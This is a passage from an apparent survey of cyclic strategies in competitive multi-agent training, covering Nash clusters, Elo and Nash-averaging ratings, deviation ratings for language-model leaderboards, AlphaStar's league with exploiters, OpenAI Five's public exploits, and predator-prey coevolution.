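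They did this for eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar training. All nine games had the predicted shape, but the disc game, Colonel Blotto and a simplified form of poker did not. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger, because the strongest players have to choose at random among all orderings of the same numbers.

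The choice of agents may explain part of this shape. The strongest agents in the board games are deep searches by the same algorithms, so they may form few cycles because they resemble each other. The AlphaStar table has a narrow bottom even though none of its agents tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that later agents trained to beat the early ones, which never trained to defend themselves. The table therefore reflects AlphaStar's training as much as StarCraft. Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycling, since agents that merely draw with each other can end up in the same cluster.

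### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training on these tables. They started with a population of the weakest agents. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent in the table that beat the current population on average. This imitated a learning algorithm that makes only as much progress as necessary.

Small populations cycled in all nine games. Somewhat larger ones got stronger before getting stuck in a cycle at a higher level. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population reached the best agent in almost every experiment. A population of one was sufficient in a purely transitive game. No population was large enough in the disc game.

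A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the critical size. If the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new agent that beats every member must come from a higher cluster. This is because an agent that beats every member also beats any mixture of them, and no agent at the cluster's level or below can beat its equilibrium mixture. The population therefore must be large enough to include every style at its current level. An agent that starts out strong, because it uses search or has learned from human games, starts at a level where the top is narrower, so it needs fewer opponents.

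The simulation is easier than real training in one respect, because each new agent is picked from a finished table instead of being trained. The critical sizes also depend on which agents are in the table. So the experiment supports keeping a varied pool of opponents, but it doesn't show how large the pool should be.

### Cycles with more steps than anyone could play

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that many real games contain enormously long cycles. Suppose each player can make enough free choices early in the game to send the other n bits of information, with either side still able to win afterwards. Then the following recipe gives 2^n strategies with any pattern of wins and losses:

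1. Give each strategy its own number, and write a table that decides who beats whom.
2. At the start of a game, each player signals its number through its moves.
3. Both players look up the result in the table.
4. They play so as to produce it, with the loser losing on purpose.

If players can exchange n bits through their moves while either can still win or lose, each can signal which of 2^n strategies it is using, and a fixed table can decide which strategy wins. If strategy 2 beats strategy 1 in that table, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 and so on, and strategy 1 beats the last, the strategies form a cycle of length 2^n. In tic-tac-toe the players can exchange 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go each player can convey about 1,000 bits through the order in which it fills half of the board, and can still lose by resigning, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

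These artificial strategies throw away games on a signal, so nobody who wants to win would play them, and training that rewards winning is unlikely to produce them. The proof shows how much room there is for cycles in the middle of the stack, but only records of actual play can show how many occur among players trying to win.

### Human chess and Xiangqi

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the spinning-top structure in over one billion records of human games from two chess websites. Game records don't list a player's full strategy, so they grouped players by rating and treated each rating band as one strategy. Each entry in their table of results is the average result between two bands, with both colours. If two bands had no recorded games against each other, they used the result that the ratings predicted.

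The size of the Nash clusters and the number of rock-paper-scissors loops both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. When Sanjaya and colleagues repeated the simulated training on these tables, populations of 50 or more converged.

This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. A rating band contains players of many styles, and averaging over them hides the differences that let one style counter another. Neighbouring bands score close to 50% against each other, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead and create a false cycle. Missing results are filled in with predictions from ratings, which can't contain a cycle, so each one makes the table look more transitive. Results are most likely to be missing at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, and this could make both ends of the spinning top look narrower than they are.

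Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles are one reason many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since they would have to learn answers to many different styles. This is possible, but the only evidence is that cycles and players are both most common around the same ratings, and most players would have middling ratings even if chess had no cycles.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most cycling at middling ratings. With so few games, its table probably relies more heavily on predicted results. The paper also reports a loop among three successive versions of a program trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third apparently beat the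 first 63% of the time, though the paper garbles the last pairing. Each pair played at least 100 games. Chance typically moves a win rate over 100 games by about five percentage points, so the second version could easily be no stronger than the third, in which case there is no loop.

Li and colleagues then trained a new program, JiangJun, against the Nash mixture of its own pool, a method much like the response to the Nash described in the previous section. JiangJun beat their AlphaZero program 85% of the time and won over 99% of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat. They also trained attackers to find each program's weaknesses. These attackers won 8.4% of their games against JiangJun and 25.5% against the AlphaZero program. JiangJun is therefore probably harder to exploit, but better attackers might win more often against either program.

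### Why similar agents form a ladder

Trained agents often line up from worst to best, even though most games have a lot of room for cycles. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, offer an explanation that applies even when the wider game is highly cyclic. Suppose each agent is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and results change smoothly as those numbers change. Among agents with similar numbers, the result of a match is then nearly a linear function of the two players' numbers. Swapping the players must flip the sign of the result, so a linear result must be the difference between two ratings, which can't produce a cycle.

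The disc game shows how this works. Its payoff is φ(v, w) = v1·w2 − v2·w1. Take two agents near a point z, and write them as v = z + a and w = z + b, where a and b are small. Multiplying out gives

φ(v, w) = (a1·z2 − a2·z1) − (b1·z2 − b2·z1) + (a1·b2 − a2·b1)

The first bracket depends only on v and the second only on w, so together they are a difference of ratings. The third is the cyclic part, a product of two small numbers. If the agents move ten times closer to z, the rating part shrinks by a factor of ten and the cyclic part by a factor of a hundred. A small patch of the disc game therefore looks almost perfectly transitive, even though the whole game is cyclic.

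At the centre of the disc, z is zero, so the rating part vanishes and only the cyclic part remains, however close the agents are. Cebra and Strang expect something similar when training approaches a local peak, where small changes to an agent have little effect on its rating. Their result also requires agents to be closer together in rough games, where small changes to an agent can change its results abruptly. When they simulated evolution in several kinds of game, the agents in each population became more alike and their contests more transitive in almost every case.

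This offers a second explanation for the spinning top's narrow upper end. Strong agents may form a ladder because few good styles exist, as Czarnecki and colleagues propose, or because training and sampling produced strong agents that resemble each other. Researchers would need strong agents from very different sources to separate the two explanations. The Go loop is a small example, as it involved two differently built versions of AlphaGo and an unrelated program.

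Recent checkpoints from one training run are very similar, so a ranking in which each beats the earlier ones is weak evidence of progress. In the disc game with one-degree steps, each of the latest 100 versions beats all the earlier ones in that group, and the newest wins up to 70% of its games against them, but none is better than any other in the game as a whole. Testing against much older checkpoints, or against agents from a separate run, is more likely to reveal the cycle.

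### Elo ratings

Chess organisations, Go servers and AI laboratories usually summarise results with *Elo ratings*, named after Arpad Elo, who devised them for chess. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

After a game, A's rating changes by K·(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. If two players with equal ratings meet and K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16.

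Turning the formula round gives the rating gap that corresponds to a win rate p:

r_A − r_B = 400·log10(p / (1 − p))

In the disc game's twelve-version cycle, each version beats the one before it 60% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 400·log10(1.5), or about 70 points. If each version plays only its predecessor, twelve updates add up to about 845 points. That gap implies odds of about 130 to 1 (1.5 to the twelfth power), or a 99% chance that the newest version beats the version from twelve updates earlier. The true figure is 50%, because the cycle has returned to the same agent.

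A table in which every version plays every other would remove this illusion. Each version wins half of its games overall, so all of them get the same rating. But Elo predicts 50% for every pair, while the real win rates range from 30% to 70%. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this follows from the way Elo fits results. It sets the ratings so that each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, regardless of which opponents it beat. Many different tables therefore give identical ratings.

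In their Go example, they fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, namely Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. The ratings picked the wrong winner in two of the three pairings in the loop:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | With two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

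The last column comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo. Each player gets a rating and two more numbers, c1 and c2, and the formula adds c1·d2 − c2·d1 to the rating difference, where d1 and d2 are the opponent's numbers. This added term is the payoff of the disc game, so each player has a position on the disc as well as a rating. Ordinary ratings could never reproduce this loop, although any extra numbers to fit would probably improve the predictions somewhat.

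Elo can also mispredict results in games without cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the game is transitive, but adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. Elo is accurate only when skill differences add up this way. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove that Elo fails to recover the transitive part of some simple transitive games, and propose a rating that does.

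### One extra pair of scissors

Averages and Elo ratings also depend on how many copies of each opponent are in the table. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, every move averages zero. Suppose somebody adds a second player that always plays scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors (copy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/4 |
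| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors (copy) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now looks like the best move and paper like the worst, even though the rules haven't changed and no new strategy has appeared. More copies of scissors would widen the gap.

An opponent pool in self-play can easily fill with near-copies of one style if the designer saves checkpoints often during a long period in which the agent hardly changes. An agent that beats this style then gets a high win rate, and training that samples evenly from the pool rewards it. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of the same effect when Elo ratings guide a search for better training settings, because an agent's rating rises when the population contains many copies of something it beats.

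### Nash averaging

Their remedy is *Nash averaging*, which replaces the plain average with an average over the equilibrium mixture of the table:

rating of i = Σ p_j · φ(i, j), summed over all agents j

Here φ(i, j) is the result of agent i against agent j, and p_j is the weight of agent j in the Nash equilibrium. If a table has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In the table with two pairs of scissors, rock and paper each keep a weight of one third, and the two copies of scissors share the remaining third. Every move rates zero, as it did without the copy.

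Among the three Go programs, the value version's win rate against the policy version is 20 points above 50%, the policy version's against Zen is 50 points above, and Zen's against the value version is 10 points above. In a loop of three, each agent's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The value version gets 62.5%, Zen 25% and the policy version 12.5%, and all three have a rating of zero. A plain average would rank the policy version first because it beats Zen so heavily, even though it usually loses to the value version.

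All agents with positive weight in the equilibrium get the same rating. These ties are a strength, but they also mean that the ratings can't be used to choose among those agents. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to tables of agents against tasks, where one side picks an agent and the other picks a task on which that agent does badly. This put human players level with the best agents on a set of Atari video games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a rating may depend on only a few tasks, however many are available. It also points out that important tasks can't be given more weight, because the method ignores copies.

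Voting is one alternative. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a version in which each of 57 Atari games is a voter that ranks agents by score. Some voting rules are also unaffected by copies, but rankings leave out margins, so a tiny lead on a task counts the same as a huge one.

### Rating language models

Chatbot Arena, a public website, compares language models head to head. A user enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns these votes into Elo-style ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular kinds of prompt dominate such results, just as extra copies of scissors do in rock-paper-scissors. Anyone could also deliberately raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

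Nash averaging doesn't fit this case well because it handles only two players with opposed interests. Marris and colleagues treat the comparison as a game among three. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task. If T(m, t) is the score of model m on task t, the payoffs are

first model player: T(m, t) − T(m′, t)

second model player: T(m′, t) − T(m, t)

task player: the size of the difference, |T(m, t) − T(m′, t)|

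The task player gains by choosing tasks that separate the two models. It earns nothing from a task that every model fails, so the hardest tasks no longer dominate automatically.

Games with three players can have many unrelated Nash equilibria, and it is unclear which one to base the ratings on. Marris and colleagues use a looser concept, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint plan, possibly random, that assigns each player a choice, and no player would do better on average by ignoring the plan and always making the same choice. A model's *deviation rating* is the average change in payoff from always choosing that model instead of following the plan. It is never above zero, and the best models have ratings closest to zero.

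Many plans meet this condition. The method looks for one that minimizes the largest of these changes, fixes the ratings that reach that limit, and repeats the step for the remaining ratings. A copied model only adds a condition already on the list, so the ratings stay the same. For two players with opposed interests, the result is Nash averaging with all ratings shifted by a constant.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Averages and Elo ratings ranked the models in almost the same order, but deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a four-way tie for first. Each had a different strength, such as writing code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Deviation ratings avoid ranking specialists whose strengths don't overlap, and they give most weight to tasks that separate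 the leading models, which may not be the tasks a particular user cares about.

One study tested ratings as a fitness signal in two small games. It started with eight random strategies for each player, rated them, replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and repeated this many times. It then measured how far the surviving population was from equilibrium in the full game. Selecting by deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in both games, while selecting by plain averages did so only in the game with opposed interests and not in the one where interests were partly shared. This suggests that the choice of rating can affect what selection produces, although two small games are weak evidence for larger ones.

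### Strategies that are missing from the table

All of these methods use only the results of agents included in the table. Suppose a table for the disc game includes only versions 0 to 5 of the twelve. Version 5 beats all the others, so it ranks first by average, Elo, Nash averaging and deviation rating. Version 8 would beat it 70% of the time, but the table has no results for version 8, and playing more games between the six would only make their win rates more precise.

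A rating method can correct for a strategy that appears too often in the results, but it can't account for one that doesn't appear at all, so researchers have to search for missing strategies separately.

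## StarCraft II and Dota 2: training against past versions and dedicated exploiters

In the video game StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, then gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Players have long known that the game's strategies can counter one another in a circle. An early attack beats an opponent who has put everything into economic growth, and heavy defences beat the early attack. Economic growth beats heavy defences, because the defender has used resources on protection against an attack that never comes.

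*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the game. DeepMind trained it in a *league*, a pool of opponents that includes *exploiters*, which are trained only to find weaknesses in other agents.

### Two obstacles for plain self-play

An agent that trains only against its latest version can go round this circle, forgetting how to defend once its opponents stop attacking early.

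The other obstacle is discovering new strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but the agent would have to build them and control them well over thousands of steps before they helped it win. Until then, building aircraft makes it lose more often, so training makes it less likely to build them. Playing against old checkpoints doesn't help if none of them uses aircraft either.

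AlphaStar gets around this obstacle with human games. Every agent starts as a network that DeepMind trained to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22% of players. Later training penalizes an agent when its choices diverge from that network's. The main agents also sometimes receive a summary of one human player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, and earn extra reward for following it. AlphaStar's fitness signal is therefore the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) plus rewards and penalties that keep human strategies in use.

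### The league

DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time, divided equally among the game's three "races", which have different units and buildings. Each agent had one of three roles:

| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
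| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, plus their earlier versions while it wins less than 20% of the time | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter (6) | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

Suppose the main agents have come to defend poorly against early attacks. A main exploiter needs to learn only one such attack, since it never has to beat any other opponent. Once the attack works, a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitating network, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. The main agents keep playing against the copy until they can beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league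 can counter. When training ended after 44 days, the league contained almost 900 frozen players.

### Prioritised sampling

Fictitious play, which trains against all past strategies equally, wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* chooses past opponents according to how the agent does against them. If x_B is the agent's win rate against opponent B, then

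probability of playing B = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), summed over all candidates C

AlphaStar uses two versions of the weighting function f. One is (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The other is x(1 − x). With p = 2 and three past opponents, the shares are:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share under (1 − x)² | Share under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
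| 50% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |

The first weighting selects for agents without a bad match-up. Suppose the league has 99 players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 10% of the time. With equal sampling, the agent plays the exploiter in 1% of its games, so it can ignore the exploiter and still have a high average win rate. With (1 − x)², it plays the exploiter in 45% of its games, and that share falls only as the agent learns to beat it. Main agents normally use this weighting.

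The drawback is that an agent can spend most of its games losing to opponents it isn't ready for. The weighting x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, where a small improvement changes the result most often. This promotes fast learning but gives no extra weight to the opponents most likely to beat the agent. Main exploiters use it when they play earlier versions of the main agents, and main agents use it when they are struggling.

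### Which parts mattered

Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the method in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and shorter training. They rated each version by its results against a fixed set of test agents, on an Elo-style scale where a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's strongest standard built-in bot is rated 603. When they compared sampling rules, they also measured forgetting. At each point in training, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, and they averaged these rates over time.

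| Training opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play looks much better by rating than by worst win rate. Its rating is far above that of either method that trains only against past versions, and just 21 points below the mixture's. But its worst win rate is 46%, so at a typical moment some past version could beat it more often than not. A designer who looked only at ratings would have little reason to add old opponents.

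Self-play therefore didn't fail outright in this experiment, and its worst result, 46%, was less severe than the 30% in the disc game. The links to human play may have kept the agent from drifting further, since all four versions in the table had them.

Prioritised sampling raised the rating by 130 points over equal sampling but improved the worst result by only one percentage point. Its main benefit in this comparison seems to have been fewer wasted games, though Vinyals and colleagues report that it also made the agents less exploitable by another measure.

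Adding exploiters improved the results on both measures DeepMind used. The main agent's rating rose from 1,540 without exploiters to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The whole league's score when it and its opponents each play their best mixture of agents rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The benefit looks much larger on this second measure, partly because it counts every useful specialist in the league, even one the main agent has learned nothing from. The ratings may also favour exploiters slightly, since the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run.

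Human data made the largest difference, which DeepMind measured by rating alone:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting away | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent rated below the "very easy" built-in bot, at 418. Training against past versions couldn't teach it strategies that no agent had discovered. Self-play starting from a network trained to imitate humans added only 84 points until DeepMind penalised drift from that network, which suggests that much of the human variety disappears quickly when winning is the only goal. However, some test agents followed human-style openings, so the ratings may favour agents that stay close to human play.

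### Inside the league and on the ladder

In the full run, DeepMind played the league's members against each other and counted rock-paper-scissors loops in which each member beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million loops included at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Most groups of three include an exploiter, which explains some of the difference but probably not a factor of 15,000. Recent players also had most of the weight in the league's Nash mixture, whereas old players would keep regaining weight if the league were cycling.

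This is good evidence that the main agents weren't just cycling through the strategies the league had found. It is weaker evidence about other strategies, since similar agents can usually be ranked from weakest to strongest even in a cyclic game. So DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 agents from outside the league, each trained to follow a particular strategy, such as an early attack with gun towers ("cannon rush"). The main agents beat a growing share of these during training. The 17 agents were trained with the same learning algorithm, so the test wasn't fully independent.

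AlphaStar played against humans on Battle.net, StarCraft's official matchmaking service, with a limit of 22 actions per five seconds and a view of the map restricted like a human's. The final version won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster level, the highest league for human players, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The network trained only by imitation was already rated above 84%.

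Opponents in these matches didn't know they were playing AlphaStar. DeepMind had ended an earlier test when players identified AlphaStar after 50 games, and it later used several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to recognise. The anonymous matches gave a fair measure of average strength. They didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, because a player who meets an unknown opponent once can't study its habits.

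### OpenAI Five

OpenAI built its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, at about the same time, without using exploiters or data from human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other team's main building, the Ancient. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along three lanes between the bases. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The 20% were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to beat varied opponents because a few strategies suffice against its immediate predecessor. Each past version i has a score q_i, and the chance p_i of choosing it is proportional to e^(q_i). New versions enter with the highest score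 in the pool. When the current agent beats version i, the score falls:

q_i := q_i − 0.01 / (N·p_i)

N is the number of past versions. If all 100 versions in a pool are equally likely to be chosen, N·p_i is 1, so a win by the agent lowers that version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1% less likely to be the next opponent. A version that rarely plays has its score lowered more per defeat, which exactly offsets its smaller number of games. On average, then, a version's score falls at a rate proportional to the agent's win rate against it, nine times as fast at 90% as at 10%.

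An old version's score never rises, so if the agent forgets how to beat that version, the agent faces it more often only as the other versions' scores fall. AlphaStar's rule can respond sooner because it uses current win rates.

The appendix on self-play explains the 80/20 split but doesn't compare it with other splits. Berner and colleagues also say that they set many details of the system without fully testing them because each experiment was so expensive. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI Five's success how much the past opponents contributed. Training games also varied because OpenAI randomised the heroes, their items and their starting strength.

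The fitness signal combined winning with rewards for things like killing enemies and damaging buildings, minus what the other team earned. OpenAI found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it beat the unaltered version about 55% of the time. Berner and colleagues think training probably missed this improvement because the change left the total reward about the same.

During training, OpenAI tracked progress against 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and it also tested the system against outside professional teams. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost four of five games against three strong teams. From October 2018 to April 2019, it won all twelve of its listed games against four professional teams, including two against the world champions, OG. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation.

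### What the public found

After the OG match, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play started. Without them, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, and one of them won ten in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team did it:

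- Its players spread out across the lanes to attack buildings and avoided large fights.
- They killed the creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings take much less damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so the base was hard to destroy.
- They used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings unseen.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and rushed the Ancient once it was exposed, because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

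OpenAI Five favored large group battles, so the copies of itself that it trained against probably seldom avoided fights. Training against past versions helped little if they had the same habit. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched learning off for the event, so a trick that worked once would keep working.

These tricks weren't easy to carry out. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people lost 458 games before anyone won, and quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying nobody found the kind of simple exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. But the average win rate doesn't show how badly OpenAI Five did against one skilled team with the right plan. OG's captain, N0tail, had expected something like this. Irpan (2019), a researcher who wrote about the match, quotes him as saying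 OG would surely win one game in five, and more often if they kept playing.

OpenAI had seen the same pattern with an earlier bot that played one-on-one matches. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that this bot beat several top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. Visitors to a tournament then played over 1,000 games against it and found three repeatable ways to win. In one, a player lured the bot's creeps into chasing him around the map, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell.

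One version of the bot also learned a habit that worked only against copies of itself. It began games by letting itself lose a lot of health, which baited the other copies into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play removed the habit once the copies had learned not to take the bait. People had to find and fix other weaknesses. For example, the professional player Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a healing item unusually early, which no training opponent had done, and OpenAI responded by allowing that purchase in training.

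### What exploiters can miss

A league automates some of the search for weaknesses, since its exploiters look for them before the public does. But an exploiter finds only the weaknesses that its learning algorithm can discover in the time available. AlphaStar's exploiters all started from networks trained to imitate people, so they had the same difficulty as the main agents in discovering tricks that required a long sequence of unfamiliar moves.

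An exploiter's failure is therefore hard to interpret. AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters needed more time to catch up with agents that never restarted. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild the league with fewer resources, exploiters that trained for a shorter period could hardly catch the main agent and fell further behind as training went on.

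Training a new exploiter against the finished agent is a more direct test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the highest-rated agent from each training method in a two-player game and trained a new opponent against each one until the opponent stopped improving. The exploiter succeeded against the league-trained agent 94% of the time. The paper still concludes that league training can make agents more robust than the single-player model they started from. Its league was probably much smaller than DeepMind's, so AlphaStar might have done better. But the result shows that league training alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will be hard to exploit.

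League training produces one main agent, so it works only if that agent can do well against every strategy in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, the best an agent can do no matter what the opponent plays is choose at random and tie on average. Doing well against every strategy is easier in StarCraft because a player can scout what the opponent is building and switch to the counter. League training can teach an agent to do that, but the agent still has to guess when two strategies look the same until it is too late to switch.

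Researchers can also look for weaknesses by varying the situation instead of the opponent. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for positions in simulated football where a strong trained team plays badly. The method makes small changes to a starting position and measures how much better a reference team would do from there. It keeps the positions with the largest gaps, sorted by where the ball is, so that the results cover the whole field. The search can start from positions that an exploiter would first have to learn to reach, but it may also turn up positions that would never occur in a real game.

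### The cost, and smaller leagues

Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years across all twelve. In *TStarBot-X*, giving the exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken over ten days per training period, and the league would have grown too slowly. *TStarBot-X* added more varied exploiters instead. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the league but aims to train its exploiters with less data. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) rebuilt the league, with main agents and exploiters, for simulated football.

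Several systems from 2026 use only parts of this approach. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes prioritised sampling as a way to avoid wasting games on past opponents that are too weak or too strong. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single racing agent, which races against its past versions 75% of the time and a fixed group of 20 other drivers the rest of the time. Four of those drivers learned only to set fast laps and ignore other vehicles. The rest came from various stages of separate training runs, because past versions of one agent tend to share a style. A fixed group takes little compute, but unlike an exploiter, it can't adapt to new weaknesses in the learner.

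*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker program, uses a league of fixed size together with its own past versions and some deliberately weak players. The current agent periodically plays every league member and replaces the one with the lowest Elo rating if its own rating is higher. This keeps the league strong on average. However, a specialist that beats only the current agent would have a low rating and be among the first removed, whereas AlphaStar's league keeps such players permanently.

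## Simulated bodies: predators and prey, wrestlers and hide-and-seek

In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano published experiments in which two robots evolved against each other as predator and prey. Artificial evolution varied the neural networks that controlled the robots and kept the variants that did best against current opponents. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), both sides in such early work usually improved at first, but then each kept adapting to the other's latest strategy and lost the ability to beat strategies the other had dropped. When those strategies came back, it had to relearn how to beat them.

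The robots' scores don't show this, because they depend on opponents that are changing too. Nolfi and Floreano therefore introduced the *master tournament*, a table of results for robots from each generation against opponents from all the other generations.

For example, suppose the prey alternate between two ways of escaping. A predator adapted to one of them catches 80% of the prey that use it and 30% of the prey that use the other.

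| | Prey 100 | Prey 200 | Prey 300 | Prey 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 100 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Predator 200 | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Predator 300 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Predator 400 | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The rows for generations 100 and 300 are identical, so the predator has returned to its earlier performance after 200 generations of evolution. Comparing each predator only with the previous one would miss this, because each catches the prey of its own generation far more often than the previous predator would have (80% compared with 30%). If both sides were improving, the numbers would rise down each column, because later predators would catch any given prey more often, and fall along each row, because later prey would be harder to catch.

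The cells to the right of the diagonal show how a predator does against prey from later in the run, which it never met in training. These results give some indication of global progress. Opponents from a separate run are a stricter test, because later prey in the same run descend from prey that evolved against the predator's own lineage.

### Four ways to choose opponents

The 2025 study used such tables to compare four training algorithms on a simulated version of the task. Two wheeled robots move around a walled arena three metres square. The predator scores more the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's. In each generation, the algorithm makes 40 slightly altered copies of a robot's network and tests each copy against ten opponents. It then uses the scores to estimate which changes help.

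The algorithms differ in where the opponents come from. The table's scores come from a final test in which the best predator from each of 40 training runs, ten per algorithm, faced the best prey from each run.

| Algorithm | Source of opponents | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | The best robot of every generation so far | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve (modified) | An archive of up to 25,000 robots, which drops those that another member consistently equals or outperforms | 0.34 | 0.55 |
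| Shared archive | The best robots from ten populations that evolve side by side | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 80 current opponents, with no archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist algorithm keeps 80 robots of each kind. Every 20 generations, it picks ten of them at random and finds the ten opponents that do best against them. It trains copies of the ten robots against only those opponents, then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it outperforms that robot. The algorithm therefore tends to discard changes that help against the ten training opponents but hurt against the other 70.

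With all four algorithms, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against both past and future opponents. But only Generalist improved in every phase of training, while the other three sometimes got worse. Sampling from the whole history therefore didn't fully prevent forgetting, probably because equal sampling from a long archive gives each old style very little weight.

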